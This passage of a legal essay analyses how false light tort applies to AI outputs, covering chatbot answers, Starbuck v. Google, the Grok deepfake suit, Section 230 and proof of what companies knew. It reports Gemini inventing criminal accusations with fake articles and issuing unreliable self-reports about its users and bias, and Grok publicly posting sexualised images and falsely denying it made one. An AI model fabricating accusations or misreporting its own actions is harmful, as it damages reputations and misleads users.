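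The company will reply that Aereo's subscribers all saw the same programme and visitors to a web page all read the same words, while its own users got different text and nineteen out of twenty weren't misled. Congress also wrote the copyright definition, and no statute applies a similar definition to false light. Section 577A of the Second Restatement treats each communication to a third person as a separate publication, with an exception for a single edition of a newspaper or a single broadcast. An answer composed for one person looks more like a letter than an edition. The company also has some support from credit reporting, an older business that sends out information about named people on request. In Polin v. Dun & Bradstreet (1985), a federal appeals court held that a credit report sent to seventeen subscribers had not received publicity.

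The doctor has the better argument for adding the answers together. False light concerns the impression a person leaves with the public, so varied wording shouldn't matter if the impression is the same. A newspaper wouldn't escape liability for a smear by rewording it for each regional edition. But the doctor should count only the answers that convey the same false belief. If 90 of the 150 answers suggested that he joined the fraud and 60 suggested that he was merely incompetent, he would have 90 readers for the suggestion of fraud.

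Treating the 150 answers as one publicity would also disadvantage the plaintiff. Under the single publication rule, he could bring only one suit for all of them, and in many states the time limit would run from the first answer. A company whose tool had been misleading people for several years might therefore accept that it had published only once.

Even then, 150 readers may not be enough. That is far more than sixteen managers but fewer than most newspapers have, and much depends on who the readers are. In a town of 5,000 people, they would be 3 per cent of the population, and the doctor's patients would soon be talking about the story. If they were scattered across the country, the story might never become public knowledge anywhere.

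The number of misled readers will probably also grow. If each answer independently has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one of *n* people gets a misleading answer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51 per cent for 14 people and 95 per cent for 60. Publication to at least one person is therefore almost certain if 60 of his patients look him up. Publicity requires a much larger audience, but another 3,000 questions would add about 150 misled readers. The forward-looking part of the definition is also easier to satisfy with a tool that is still running than with a batch of old letters.

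All of this is hard to prove. An expert could put the question to the tool 200 times, and 10 misleading answers would suggest the same 5 per cent rate. But that result would be consistent with roughly 80 to 270 misled readers among the 3,000. The test would also measure the tool as it works now, and it may have worked differently when the patients asked. Only the company knows how many people asked.

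### Starbuck v. Google

In a Delaware lawsuit against Google, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck has tried to use the chatbot itself to find out how many people read its statements about him. His October 2025 complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Russell and colleagues, 2025), has one count, defamation per se, which doesn't require proof of financial loss. It lists 22 statements that Google's Gemma and Gemini models produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he sexually assaulted several women, shot a man in the leg over a parking space and joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The models supported the accusations with news articles that don't exist. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

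The evidence about readers is much weaker than the evidence about falsity. On 9 September 2025, in response to a user's prompt, Gemini generated text saying that it had given false and defamatory information about Starbuck to approximately 2,843,917 unique users. Gemini also generated text that day attributing the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Starbuck's lawyers call both passages admissions.

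The figure is poor evidence because a language model ordinarily has no record of its conversations with other people, and it generates statements about itself the same way it generated the imaginary articles. The figure's precision doesn't make it more credible, since the false accusations also contained precise details. According to the complaint, the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users in 2025. If the figure were right, the number of people misled about this one activist would equal about one in 140 of those users, which is hard to believe even over two years.

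Starbuck's complaint describes two people who approached him. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes. Another member had pulled up a Google AI biography of him, and the woman asked, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" The other was a stranger who had read something on Google AI that led him to believe Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck says the false statements also reached his children and colleagues.

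On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), she applied Delaware's lenient test for complaints, under which the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether success is possible. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that.

On publication, Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to disbelieve everything its AI had output about him except its count of the people who had received those statements. Adams replied that, at this stage, she could not infer against a plaintiff that the AI's output was never true. The system might have tracked its users, counted them correctly and not been manipulated into its answer. If so, people other than Starbuck had received something false about him, and she could infer that some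 had received the statements on his list. The two people who approached him were also enough to show publication of whatever each had read, and he did not have to name them yet.

Google also relied on the Georgia ruling in *Walters*. Adams distinguished it because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, and because Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. She refused to consider Google's disclaimers until the evidence showed which users had seen them.

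The parties agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. He must prove it about the people at Google responsible for the statements, since a company's state of mind isn't enough. Adams allowed the claim to continue. She thought an AI tool might understand its own design and report the alleged bias accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, the court would not disregard it before any evidence was in. Her more conventional reasons were that Starbuck's lawyers had written to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, and that he had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot, Bard, as far back as 2023. Adams had not seen the two letters and did not know which falsehoods they identified.

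On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law governs and doesn't presume harm from defamation. Adams found the claim survived under either state's law. The Tennessee Supreme Court held in West v. Media General that evidence of emotional distress is enough, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family.

*West* is also the decision in which Tennessee adopted false light, so Starbuck could have pleaded that tort too, but he would have faced a much harder question about his audience. Adams needed only one reader other than Starbuck for each statement, and she could leave identifying those readers for later. Publicity would require him to show that a particular false impression reached the public. The two strangers and a mothers' group are a small group by almost any standard. The 2,843,917 users, if they exist, received some falsehood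 about him, but nobody has alleged how many read that he shot a man and how many read that he was at the Capitol. Adding them together would treat many different stories as one publicity, which takes the argument for aggregation further than the clinic summary does.

A false light plaintiff would still quote her remark that Google's position would require people in "defamation-by-mass-publication cases" to describe how thousands or millions of readers came across a statement. She was thinking of millions of separate answers as a kind of mass publication, like a newspaper, although the case didn't require her to decide whether that was right.

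The ruling is a weaker precedent than the headlines suggested. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive, and a federal court would have asked whether the user count was plausible. Claims Journal said the claims were about Bard, but the 22 statements came from later models. In September 2026, law professor Clay Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* still treated the alleged admission as the case's distinctive feature. By early December 2026, nobody had reported an appeal, a settlement or a further ruling.

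### Replies that the system posts in public

Some chatbots publish their own answers. On X, a user can ask Grok for an image in a public thread, and Grok posts the result there. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days between December 2025 and January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*, which relies on Law.com's account of the case. They also allege that between 41 and 65 per cent of the images, or roughly 1.8 to 2.9 million, contained sexualised content.

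The total of 4.4 million images helps the plaintiffs argue that xAI's design was defective, but it has little bearing on publicity because it counts images rather than viewers, and most of the images depicted other people. A woman whom Grok depicted can show publicity with a single post that anyone can open, which is like the notice in the creditor's shop window.

A public post probably counts as publicity even if few people see it. In Yath v. Fairview Clinics (2009), somebody created a MySpace page disclosing that a woman had a sexually transmitted disease. The page was up for about a day and had only a handful of known viewers, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that posting private information on a publicly accessible website is publicity, however many people see it. That was also a private-facts case, and the woman lost because she couldn't prove that the defendants had made the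 page. But the court's reasoning about publicity fits false light equally well, so among the AI cases, publicity is easiest to show when a chatbot posts publicly. A post visible only to an account's approved followers would be closer to the golf club's newsletter.

### Images and answers that a user reposts

A user can also make a private output public. The neighbour gave the handcuffs image publicity in the ordinary way when she posted it for anyone to see, regardless of where it came from. The satirist did the same with the embrace video.

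Suppose one of the 150 people who read the misleading clinic summary pastes it into a 2,000-member Facebook group for the doctor's town. That post gives the summary publicity, so the doctor doesn't need to add the private answers together. But the reader posted it, and the company will say that it sent one answer to one person. Defamation law sometimes holds an original speaker responsible for a repetition the speaker had reason to expect. Section 652E contains no such rule, so a false light plaintiff would have to argue for one by analogy.

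### Publication in the Third Restatement

The American Law Institute's new defamation draft has sections on publication that change a rule online companies have long argued about. According to ALI's *Torts*, section 2 covers what constitutes publication, section 3 the failure to remove another person's content from one's land or property, section 4 distributors, and section 5 single and multiple publications.

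Robert Post, one of the draft's two reporters, explained the change to The ALI Adviser before members voted. The 1977 Restatement set out the old common-law rule for distributors of other people's words, such as libraries, bookshops and news vendors. A library that was told a book was defamatory had to take it off the shelves or be ready to defend a lawsuit. Post called this a "notice and takedown" regime and said the new draft alters it to allow for newer ways of communicating. He also said that nobody publishes a defamatory communication without actually knowing its content.

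That last point could matter a great deal to AI companies, because nobody there reads an answer before the model delivers it. If it applies to everyone, then no one at the search company published the clinic summary, and the doctor would lose both his defamation and false light claims. But Post was discussing communications that a person has transmitted, and he turned next to libraries and bookshops. On the narrower reading, the requirement protects a business that carries someone else's words but not a company whose own software composed them. The narrower reading seems more likely, since a rule designed for bookshops has little to do with a business that writes every sentence it delivers.

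The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* reprints another passage from the draft, a comment under which speakers won't be liable for utterances whose "meanings or falsity could not reasonably have been foreseen". A search company can foresee that its model will sometimes mislead people about doctors, but it can't foresee a particular sentence about a particular doctor. The comment leaves open how specific the foresight must be, and AI cases will probably depend on that.

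Section 3 may reach further than its title first suggested. The title referred to "Land or Chattels" when the Institute's Council approved the section in October 2025, according to The ALI Adviser's *October 2025 Council Meeting Update* (2025). The version put to members in May referred to "Land or Property", which sounds more likely to cover a website or an account. Section 230 may still protect a host, whatever the Restatement provides. A court would now look to section 5 for help in deciding whether 150 answers are one publication or many.

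Because the draft covers only defamation, a judge in a false light case could use any of these sections only by analogy.

### Whether anyone must intend to publish

A company will often say that it never meant to publish anything about the plaintiff. This claim is about publication only if the company means that it did not intend to communicate at all, rather than that it did not intend to convey this content.

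For defamation, section 577 of the Second Restatement requires a communication made "intentionally or by a negligent act". Volokh notes that those words describe the act of communicating, not whether the speaker knew the statement was false. Someone who writes an accusation in a private note and locks it in a desk has not published it if a burglar reads it, but someone who carelessly leaves the note where visitors will see it has. Whether the writer believed the accusation doesn't matter in either case.

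By that standard, an AI company intends to communicate, because it built the tool to deliver whatever the model generates to whoever asks. Its position resembles that of a radio station that broadcasts live telephone calls. The station doesn't know what the next caller will say, but it intends to put the caller on air. Whether the station is liable for what the caller said is a separate question, which depends on what it knew and how it behaved.

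The same approach suits publicity. Section 652E already has a separate element for what the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded. A judge who also required an intent to convey the particular content would be testing the defendant's state of mind twice, and the plaintiff could fail on publicity for a reason that belongs under the fault element. The counterargument is that a person can't sensibly "give publicity" to something nobody has seen. Post's remark about knowing the content gives that argument some support, at least if courts read the remark broadly.

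A false light claim would be doubtful if a programming error made thousands of private chats visible to search engines, even if anyone could read the chats. The company intended to send each reply to only one user. A careless disclosure can be publication for defamation, but "gives publicity" suggests something more deliberate.

### The two versions of the swimsuit image

In the public version, the chatbot posts the altered picture in a thread that anyone can open. That is publicity, even if the woman can prove only a few views. The user who requested the picture meant it to be public and to look as it did. The company meant its chatbot to reply publicly, which should be enough for publicity even though the company knew nothing of this picture, and its real defence concerns fault.

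In the private version, the only viewer is the user who supplied the photograph. The company has probably published the image for purposes of defamation, because it sent it to someone other than the woman, but it has not given the image publicity. The small-group cases don't help her much, because even if the user is her manager or former husband, he asked for the change and knows that she never posed.

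Her claim is stronger if he sends the picture to six of her colleagues. Six people would be too few under the ordinary rule in Minnesota or California, but co-workers are the kind of audience the Michigan and Illinois courts had in mind. On that theory, she would have a stronger false light claim against the user, who chose the colleagues, than against the company, whose system sent the picture only to him.

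## Who is responsible, and what they knew

A defendant is liable for false light only if it knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. The picture of the teacher in handcuffs and the clinic summary both leave a false impression. The neighbour looked at the picture before posting it, but nobody at the search company read the summary before 150 people received it, and probably nobody there had heard of the doctor. A plaintiff therefore has to make a separate case against the user, the host, the deployer and the developer. The court will ask whether each one gave publicity to the depiction, whether Section 230 protects it and what it knew.

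### The required state of mind

Section 652E requires that the defendant knew of or recklessly disregarded both the falsity of the matter and the false light in which it placed the plaintiff. Courts seldom needed to separate these requirements in newspaper cases, because a reporter who invents a scene normally expects readers to believe it. They would often need to separate them for AI depictions. A company whose chatbot redraws a photograph knows that the new picture shows something that never happened, but it may expect a label to stop viewers from believing it. Every sentence in the clinic summary is accurate, so any fault must concern the impression the summary gives.

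The requirement comes from *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). In 1952 three escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children in their home near Philadelphia for nineteen hours, treated them politely and left them unharmed. Joseph Hayes then published *The Desperate Hours*, a novel in which convicts beat and abuse a family, and adapted it as a play. *Life* magazine presented the play as a re-enactment of the Hills' ordeal and photographed the cast in the family's former house. One picture showed a convict roughing up the son. Hill sued under New York's privacy statute and eventually won $30,000.

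The Supreme Court set the award aside because the trial judge hadn't told the jurors they must find that the defendant knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Court held that the First Amendment requires this finding when someone sues over a false report on a matter of public interest. It had adopted the same rule three years earlier for public officials' libel suits and, as Schwartz describes, now extended it to false light.

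The *Life* writer's first draft had called the play "somewhat fictionalized". A researcher put a question mark over those words and an editor cut them, although the writer's file held clippings that described the real incident as non-violent. The justices thought a jury could find this either careless or reckless. A year later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, the Court explained that a reckless publisher is one who in fact had serious doubts about the truth. Failing to check the facts is not recklessness by itself, but deliberately avoiding the truth can be.

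In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974) the Court reinstated a jury's $60,000 false light award against the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* and its reporter Joseph Eszterhas. Melvin Cantrell had died in a bridge collapse on the Ohio River, and Eszterhas visited his family for a follow-up feature. The widow, Margaret Cantrell, was out. Eszterhas talked to the children but wrote as though he had seen her, reporting that she wore "the same mask of non-expression" as at the funeral. He must have known this was untrue. The Court did not reinstate the award against the photographer, whose pictures were accurate.

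No editor at the *Plain Dealer* knew that Eszterhas had invented material, but the newspaper was liable because an employer answers for what employees do in the course of their jobs. When an AI model invents a scene, no employee has invented it. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law takes the position that a computer program can't be an agent, so a plaintiff can't treat the model as a dishonest employee and charge the company with what the model "knew". The plaintiff has to find a person whose knowledge can be attributed to the company.

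### Whether negligence is enough

Courts disagree about whether a private plaintiff can win a false light claim by proving only negligence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states adopt that standard for private plaintiffs in defamation cases. Six months later, in *Cantrell*, it left open whether states can do the same for false light. Schwartz thinks *Gertz* could be read to allow it.

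In *Wood v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), the Fifth Circuit held that negligence was enough for false light liability. A neighbour had stolen a nude photograph of LaJuan Wood from her home and sent it to *Hustler* with a forged consent form, and the magazine published it after a careless check. Wood sued under Texas law, which no longer recognises false light, but courts elsewhere can still use the reasoning.

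Tennessee requires knowledge or recklessness if the plaintiff is a public figure or the subject is a matter of public concern, and negligence otherwise. California's pattern jury instruction includes wording for either standard. Ohio adopted the Restatement's text, so the teacher must prove there that the neighbour knew or was reckless.

A negligence standard would help the woman in the swimsuit image most, because her appearance is not a matter of public concern. It probably wouldn't help the doctor, because fraud by a clinic is a matter of public concern, so even a Tennessee court would hold him to the stricter standard. The difference is large in a suit against an AI company, because a plaintiff who only has to prove negligence can point to a missing safeguard without showing what anybody at the company thought.

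### Section 230 and generated content

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it helped to make.

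Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), a stranger created a fake dating profile of an actress. The Ninth Circuit held the dating site immune, even though its questionnaire had shaped the profile, because the stranger chose the answers. Five years later the same court denied Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, part of the immunity it claimed, because the site had required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children.

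*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is the most helpful precedent for the company behind the clinic summary. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a result that put the words "indecency with a child" just before the name of his lawsuit. The words came from the case next to his in a list of Texas decisions, and Google's software had cut the text so that the two cases looked like one. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune under Section 230, although the company had left the result up after he complained. His case was a strong example of accurate words in a misleading arrangement, but it ended before anyone considered what Google knew.

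But Google had only trimmed somebody else's text. A generative model writes new sentences in an order that none of its sources used, so the false impression about the doctor comes from the summary itself. Volokh has argued since 2023 that AI companies have no Section 230 defence for what their programs compose. Google didn't raise that defence when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit.

*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* tests the argument in a related setting. Investors alleged that Facebook and Instagram advertisements had drawn them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. The scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Meta called its tools neutral and said the scammers had supplied all the offending content.

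On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for northern California, rejected that defence at the pleading stage. He reasoned that Section 230 lets a service structure what its users provide but not create the information itself, as *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, explains. He accepted that Meta's software would not have produced the claims without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one possible reading of the ruling, that Section 230 doesn't cover whatever a model newly writes but still covers text it copies from its index or from the user.

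Seeborg reached the opposite result that day in a companion case whose plaintiffs were closer to false light plaintiffs. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), investment advisers and brokers complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified fake advertisements showing them endorsing penny stocks. Seeborg dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses. A person depicted in a fake should therefore allege, if it is true, that the company's tools made the fake, because an allegation that the tools spread it won't get past Section 230.

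The *Bouck* plaintiffs won the March ruling, but Seeborg dismissed their case on 11 June. He agreed with Meta that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the case was about its own false statements to people buying securities, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. That statute has nothing to do with false light, so the March reasoning is still useful to a plaintiff like the doctor. However, it is only one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and Meta has no reason to appeal a point that no longer affects the outcome.

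The reasoning is most convincing when the model added the falsehood. If the user asked for "my neighbour talking to the police" and the model added the handcuffs, the falsehood came from the company's software. If the prompt was "put her in handcuffs", the company can say that it drew what the user described and that the unlawful part came from the user, as in *Carafano*. *Bouck* weighs against that answer too, since the scammers had also told the tool what they wanted.

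### The user

Posting a depiction publicly meets the tort's publicity requirement, and Section 230 does not protect someone who helped create it. The neighbour wrote the prompt for the picture and its caption, so the only real dispute is what she knew.

She knew the picture was synthetic because she had asked for it, which satisfies the first half of the requirement, at least if the picture counts as the false matter. If she also knew that the teacher was only a witness, the second half is easily satisfied too. Even if the model added the handcuffs unasked, she saw them together with the true caption and no label, and nobody in that position could seriously doubt what viewers would conclude.

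Her best defence is that she believed the teacher had been arrested. If she honestly did, she invented the image without knowing that it created a false light. The caption counts against her, because someone who believed in the arrest would most naturally have written "Arrested on Tuesday". She wrote "Questioned", which suggests that she knew the teacher had only been questioned and let the picture imply an arrest. The original prompt, any messages to friends and her response when the teacher complained would also be useful evidence. In Ohio the teacher has a good chance of proving knowledge, and a better one of proving recklessness.

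People who share the neighbour's post are in a much safer position. Section 230 protects users as well as companies, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court held a woman immune after she reposted someone else's article to internet newsgroups. Most people who share a post also don't know that it is false.

Section 230 may protect users who post a chatbot's answers even if it doesn't protect the company. If an answer is the company's own content, it may count as information from "another" provider when a user posts it. The patient who pasted the clinic summary into the town's Facebook group could then claim the protection. A user who had steered the model towards the accusation couldn't, because they would have helped to develop it. If the patient simply believed the summary, they would lack the knowledge needed for liability anyway, so the doctor would be left with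 only the company to sue.

### The host

The social network that carries the neighbour's post will almost certainly escape liability, because somebody else supplied the picture and the words. Courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a complaint doesn't remove a host's protection for content that others supply. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, and the advertisements gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran told AOL that they were fake, and more appeared, but he lost his case. The host's knowledge that the picture is false therefore makes no difference to a false light claim against it.

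The protection covers only content the host did not help to make. If the network's software writes a headline such as "Local teacher arrested" above the neighbour's post, that headline is the network's work. When one company runs the network and offers the image tool, a court should consider the two activities separately. A woman may have no claim over the network's refusal to remove a picture but still have one over the chatbot's part in making and posting it.

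### What a deployer can know

A deployer whose chatbot replies in public gives publicity to what it posts. If the chatbot answers people privately, the deployer may still meet the publicity requirement if a court counts the answers together. Section 230 probably doesn't protect content that the model composed. Most claims against deployers will therefore depend on what the deployer knew, and plaintiffs have tried three ways of proving that.

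The simplest argument for actual malice is that the company knows its model makes things up. That argument failed in *Walters*. Marc Fuller, writing for the Dallas Bar Association (2026), notes that OpenAI's general awareness of hallucinations was not enough to show actual malice. Newspapers also know that they will print some mistakes each year, but that knowledge doesn't make every mistake reckless.

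The argument might be stronger if the search company's own tests had shown that its tool misleads one in twenty of the people who ask about this doctor. The company could still say that any single answer was 95 per cent likely to be fair, and the Supreme Court has described recklessness as a high degree of awareness of *probable* falsity. But the company could be practically certain that 3,000 answers would mislead many people. So if a court treats the answers as a single publicity, the company knew that the publicity would create a false light. If it treats each answer as a separate communication, the doctor is likely to lose on both publicity and knowledge. But companies test their tools on broad kinds of question, and few will have measured anything about one doctor.

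Notice of a specific falsehood is much stronger evidence, but it has to reach the people responsible. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had articles in its own files that contradicted an advertisement it ran. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the files didn't show what the staff responsible for the advertisement had in mind. The rule matters for AI tools because they often retrieve documents that contradict their answers. A court record in a tool's search results showing that the doctor reported the fraud is like an article in the newspaper's files.

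A complaint letter is different because a person normally reads it. Adams let Starbuck's case proceed partly because his letters to Google's legal department might have reached whoever monitors the outputs, remarking that managing such tools is a team effort. The letter should include proof, since courts don't expect publishers to believe every denial. The doctor could attach a screenshot of the misleading answer and a document from the prosecutors identifying him as the person who came forward.

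Notice counts only for answers the tool gives after the company receives it. The 150 people who had already read the misleading version don't count toward the claim, because nobody at the company knew about the problem then. If another 1,000 people ask after the letter arrives and the tool hasn't changed, about 50 more will be misled, and the doctor has to show that those 50 answers amount to publicity.

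The company can stop its tool from answering questions about a particular person. It may say that it can't remove an impression that the model composes afresh each time, which is partly true, since it can't delete a sentence before the model writes it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a culprit in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He dropped the matter, and users later found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write his name. Blocking a name is crude and could hide true information about a public official, but because it is possible, a company would find it hard to argue that it could do nothing.

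Companies increasingly use software to handle complaints and reviews, which raises the question of whether they can avoid knowledge by having no person look. Judge Seeborg was unsympathetic to this idea in *Bouck*. He thought a cursory look at the advertisement would have aroused suspicion, and when Meta answered that no person had looked, he called the answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. A post on Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for not addressing when a machine knows something, or whether leaving review to a machine amounts to wilful blindness. The criticism is fair, and Seeborg was considering a claim of aiding fraud, not the constitutional test for actual malice. Automated review is reasonable for a company that receives millions of complaints. It looks more like deliberate avoidance if the company sends complaints about its own model's statements to a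 system that never passes any of them to a person.

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that courts will start ordering AI companies to hand over logs showing their moderation filters and how they handled complaints. Plaintiffs will need these records because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether anyone at the company read a complaint letter.

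### Design choices and Doe v. xAI

Plaintiffs can also argue that the company designed its tool to produce this kind of falsehood. The proposed class action in San José over Grok develops this argument most fully. The original complaint, *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (Rios, 2026), dated 23 January 2026, describes one woman from South Carolina who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had used it to make and publicly post a picture of her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to show that it was fake.

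She reported the picture several times a day. She also complained to Grok, which generated a denial that it had made the picture or could edit images. X removed the picture on the third day, after more than a hundred people had viewed it. She says that she lost about five hours' pay while getting it removed and telling people it was fake, and that she worried people would think she had taken the photograph herself.

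The complaint has eleven counts:

- design defect
- manufacturing defect
- negligence
- public nuisance
- appropriation of likeness
- violation of California's right of publicity statute
- defamation
- intentional infliction of emotional distress
- intrusion into private affairs
- violation of the privacy right in California's constitution
- unfair competition

The complaint doesn't include a false light claim, although its defamation count reads much like one. It alleges that the images "created a false impression" that the women had posed for revealing photographs and had consented to them. The lawyers may have left false light out because South Carolina hasn't clearly adopted it, or because California judges tend to dismiss it when it repeats a defamation claim.

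To show xAI's state of mind, the complaint relies on how the company designed and promoted Grok. It alleges that xAI advertised a "spicy" mode and published instructions telling Grok that by default it had no restrictions on adult sexual content. It also alleges that xAI skipped safeguards its competitors use, including filtering sexual material out of the training data, paying outsiders to try to defeat the protections before release, blocking suspicious prompts, and checking each finished image before anyone sees it. According to the complaint, xAI still had Grok post its pictures publicly.

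These allegations fit false light's two-part test better than they fit defamation. xAI could know the woman's picture was false without seeing it, because a tool that redraws clothed people in bikinis produces only false pictures of them. It could also foresee what viewers would believe without knowing her, because realistic pictures were appearing unlabeled in public threads. xAI can respond that viewers could see the user's request above the picture, and that permitting a kind of image is different from knowing about this one.

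The timing will matter for recklessness. According to a report cited by Baldocchi, the detection company Copyleaks had published an account of the trend by 31 December 2025, three days before the woman found her picture. xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on 8 January. A picture made on 9 January would support a stronger case than hers, because by then everybody responsible for Grok must have known what it was producing.

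Three more plaintiffs have since joined, according to KQED. A person from Ohio says Grok posted at least six altered images in two days. A man from New Jersey says he found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph of himself. The fourth plaintiff, a second woman from South Carolina, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. Her injury may be the worst of the four, but she would have great difficulty proving publicity because those images did not appear on X.

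The rulings so far are procedural. On 30 July 2026 the court let all four plaintiffs keep their names out of public filings, according to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*. It reasoned that critics of Grok had commonly faced harassment and that anyone who learned the plaintiffs' names could use the same technology to make more images of them. KQED also reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected xAI's attempt to overturn an earlier order allowing pseudonyms. In his other reported ruling, in September, he refused to transfer the case or to pause it, which xAI had wanted because of related criminal proceedings.

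Pitts hasn't ruled on Section 230 or on whether any of the claims is sound. His earlier decision in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) may indicate how he would approach Section 230. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements that showed him endorsing frauds. In his *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Pitts declined to apply Section 230 at that stage because Meta's own tools might have contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful. Seeborg relied on that order in *Bouck*. Grok's alleged contribution is greater, since it made the whole picture.

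As of early December 2026, no American court seems to have ruled on a false light claim over AI-generated content. The decisions so far concern defamation, as in *Walters* and *Starbuck*, or threshold questions, as in *Doe* and the St. Clair litigation against the same company. Every conclusion about how the tort applies to AI therefore rests on analogy.

### The developer

Sometimes the company that trained the model isn't the one offering it to the public. The search company might license its model from a laboratory, or run one that the laboratory released for anyone to download. The laboratory then sends nothing to the public and, like a firm that sells printing presses, has probably not given publicity to anything. Section 230 hardly matters to the laboratory because it isn't a publisher. The laboratory also knows less than anyone about particular outputs.

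The developer still has the most control over what the model will do in general. Lawyers who find this unsatisfactory usually propose a different account of what an AI company is. The choice among the three main alternatives affects deployers as much as developers.

### Speaker, distributor or product maker

The simplest account treats the company as the speaker of whatever its model generates, because it owns the system, sells the answers and is the only party that could have made them different. On this account, Section 230 shouldn't apply. The usual objection is that a court would be holding the company responsible for sentences that no person chose or meant. This matters less in false light than in a strict liability tort, because a company that didn't know about the false impression won't owe damages. A company that denies being a speaker also has a weaker claim to the protection in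 *Time v. Hill*, which exists to give speakers room for error.

Other lawyers, including Lidsky according to Fuller, compare AI companies to distributors such as bookshops, which become liable once they have notice. This approach is attractive for AI because it excuses the unforeseeable first error, gives people like the doctor a clear way to complain, and gives the company a reason to act.

The comparison fails because an AI tool composes what it delivers. Section 230 creates a second problem. If the output were somebody else's material, *Zeran* would protect the company even after notice, and the doctor would have no remedy against it. To keep the notice rule, a court would have to hold that the company is enough of an author to lose Section 230's protection but not enough of one to count as a publisher. A court could do that, but it could reach nearly the same result more easily by treating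 the company as a speaker that is liable only if it knows of the falsehood. Under either approach, liability in practice begins when somebody complains.

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026), which focuses on sexual deepfakes, argues for a third approach: treating the company as a product manufacturer. It points out that victims often can't identify the user or collect money from him, and that Section 230 protects the platform. The companies that develop the tools are rich, profit from them and are best placed to make them safer. Under this approach, a generator is defectively designed if it lets people easily, anonymously and untraceably make sexually explicit deepfakes of identifiable individuals. A victim could recover compensation or, under another theory, the company's profits.

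The main advantage of a design-defect claim is that plaintiffs don't have to prove what the company knew. Under New York law, as Baldocchi describes it, the plaintiff must show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in the injury, and the jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. For sexual images of real people who haven't consented, a jury could easily find that the risks outweigh the usefulness. A design-defect claim is also the clearest way to hold liable a developer that never communicated with anyone.

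There are serious objections to applying products liability here. The doctrine developed around physical injuries, and humiliation is a different kind of harm. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose what to eat, and the Ninth Circuit refused to apply products liability to the book's contents because of the effect on the free exchange of ideas. An image generator is software that performs a task, so it is less like a book than a chatbot's written answer is. Even so, a jury weighing the risks and benefits of a satirical video would be judging speech. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that their theory may not reach political deepfakes, but expect safeguards against sexual deepfakes to reduce political ones indirectly.

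A plaintiff can win on this design-defect theory without proving false light, because a generator can be defective whether or not anybody believes its pictures. The theory therefore suits the labelled swimsuit image, where the false impression is doubtful. It fits the clinic summary poorly, because although a company can block requests to undress people, it is much harder to identify a design that would answer questions about doctors without ever putting accurate sentences in an unfair order.

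### The company behind the clinic summary

The search company is the only defendant worth suing for the doctor. The patients who asked either told no one what they read or believed it, and the web pages behind the summary were accurate. If the search company licensed the model from another developer, that developer did not give publicity to anything.

Section 230 probably won't protect the search company, since its tool wrote the sentences and chose their order, though the company would cite *O'Kroley* with some confidence. Its better defence is that nobody there knew the summary was misleading. Before any complaint, general awareness that summaries sometimes go wrong is not enough under *Walters*, so the doctor would lose in any state that requires knowledge or recklessness.

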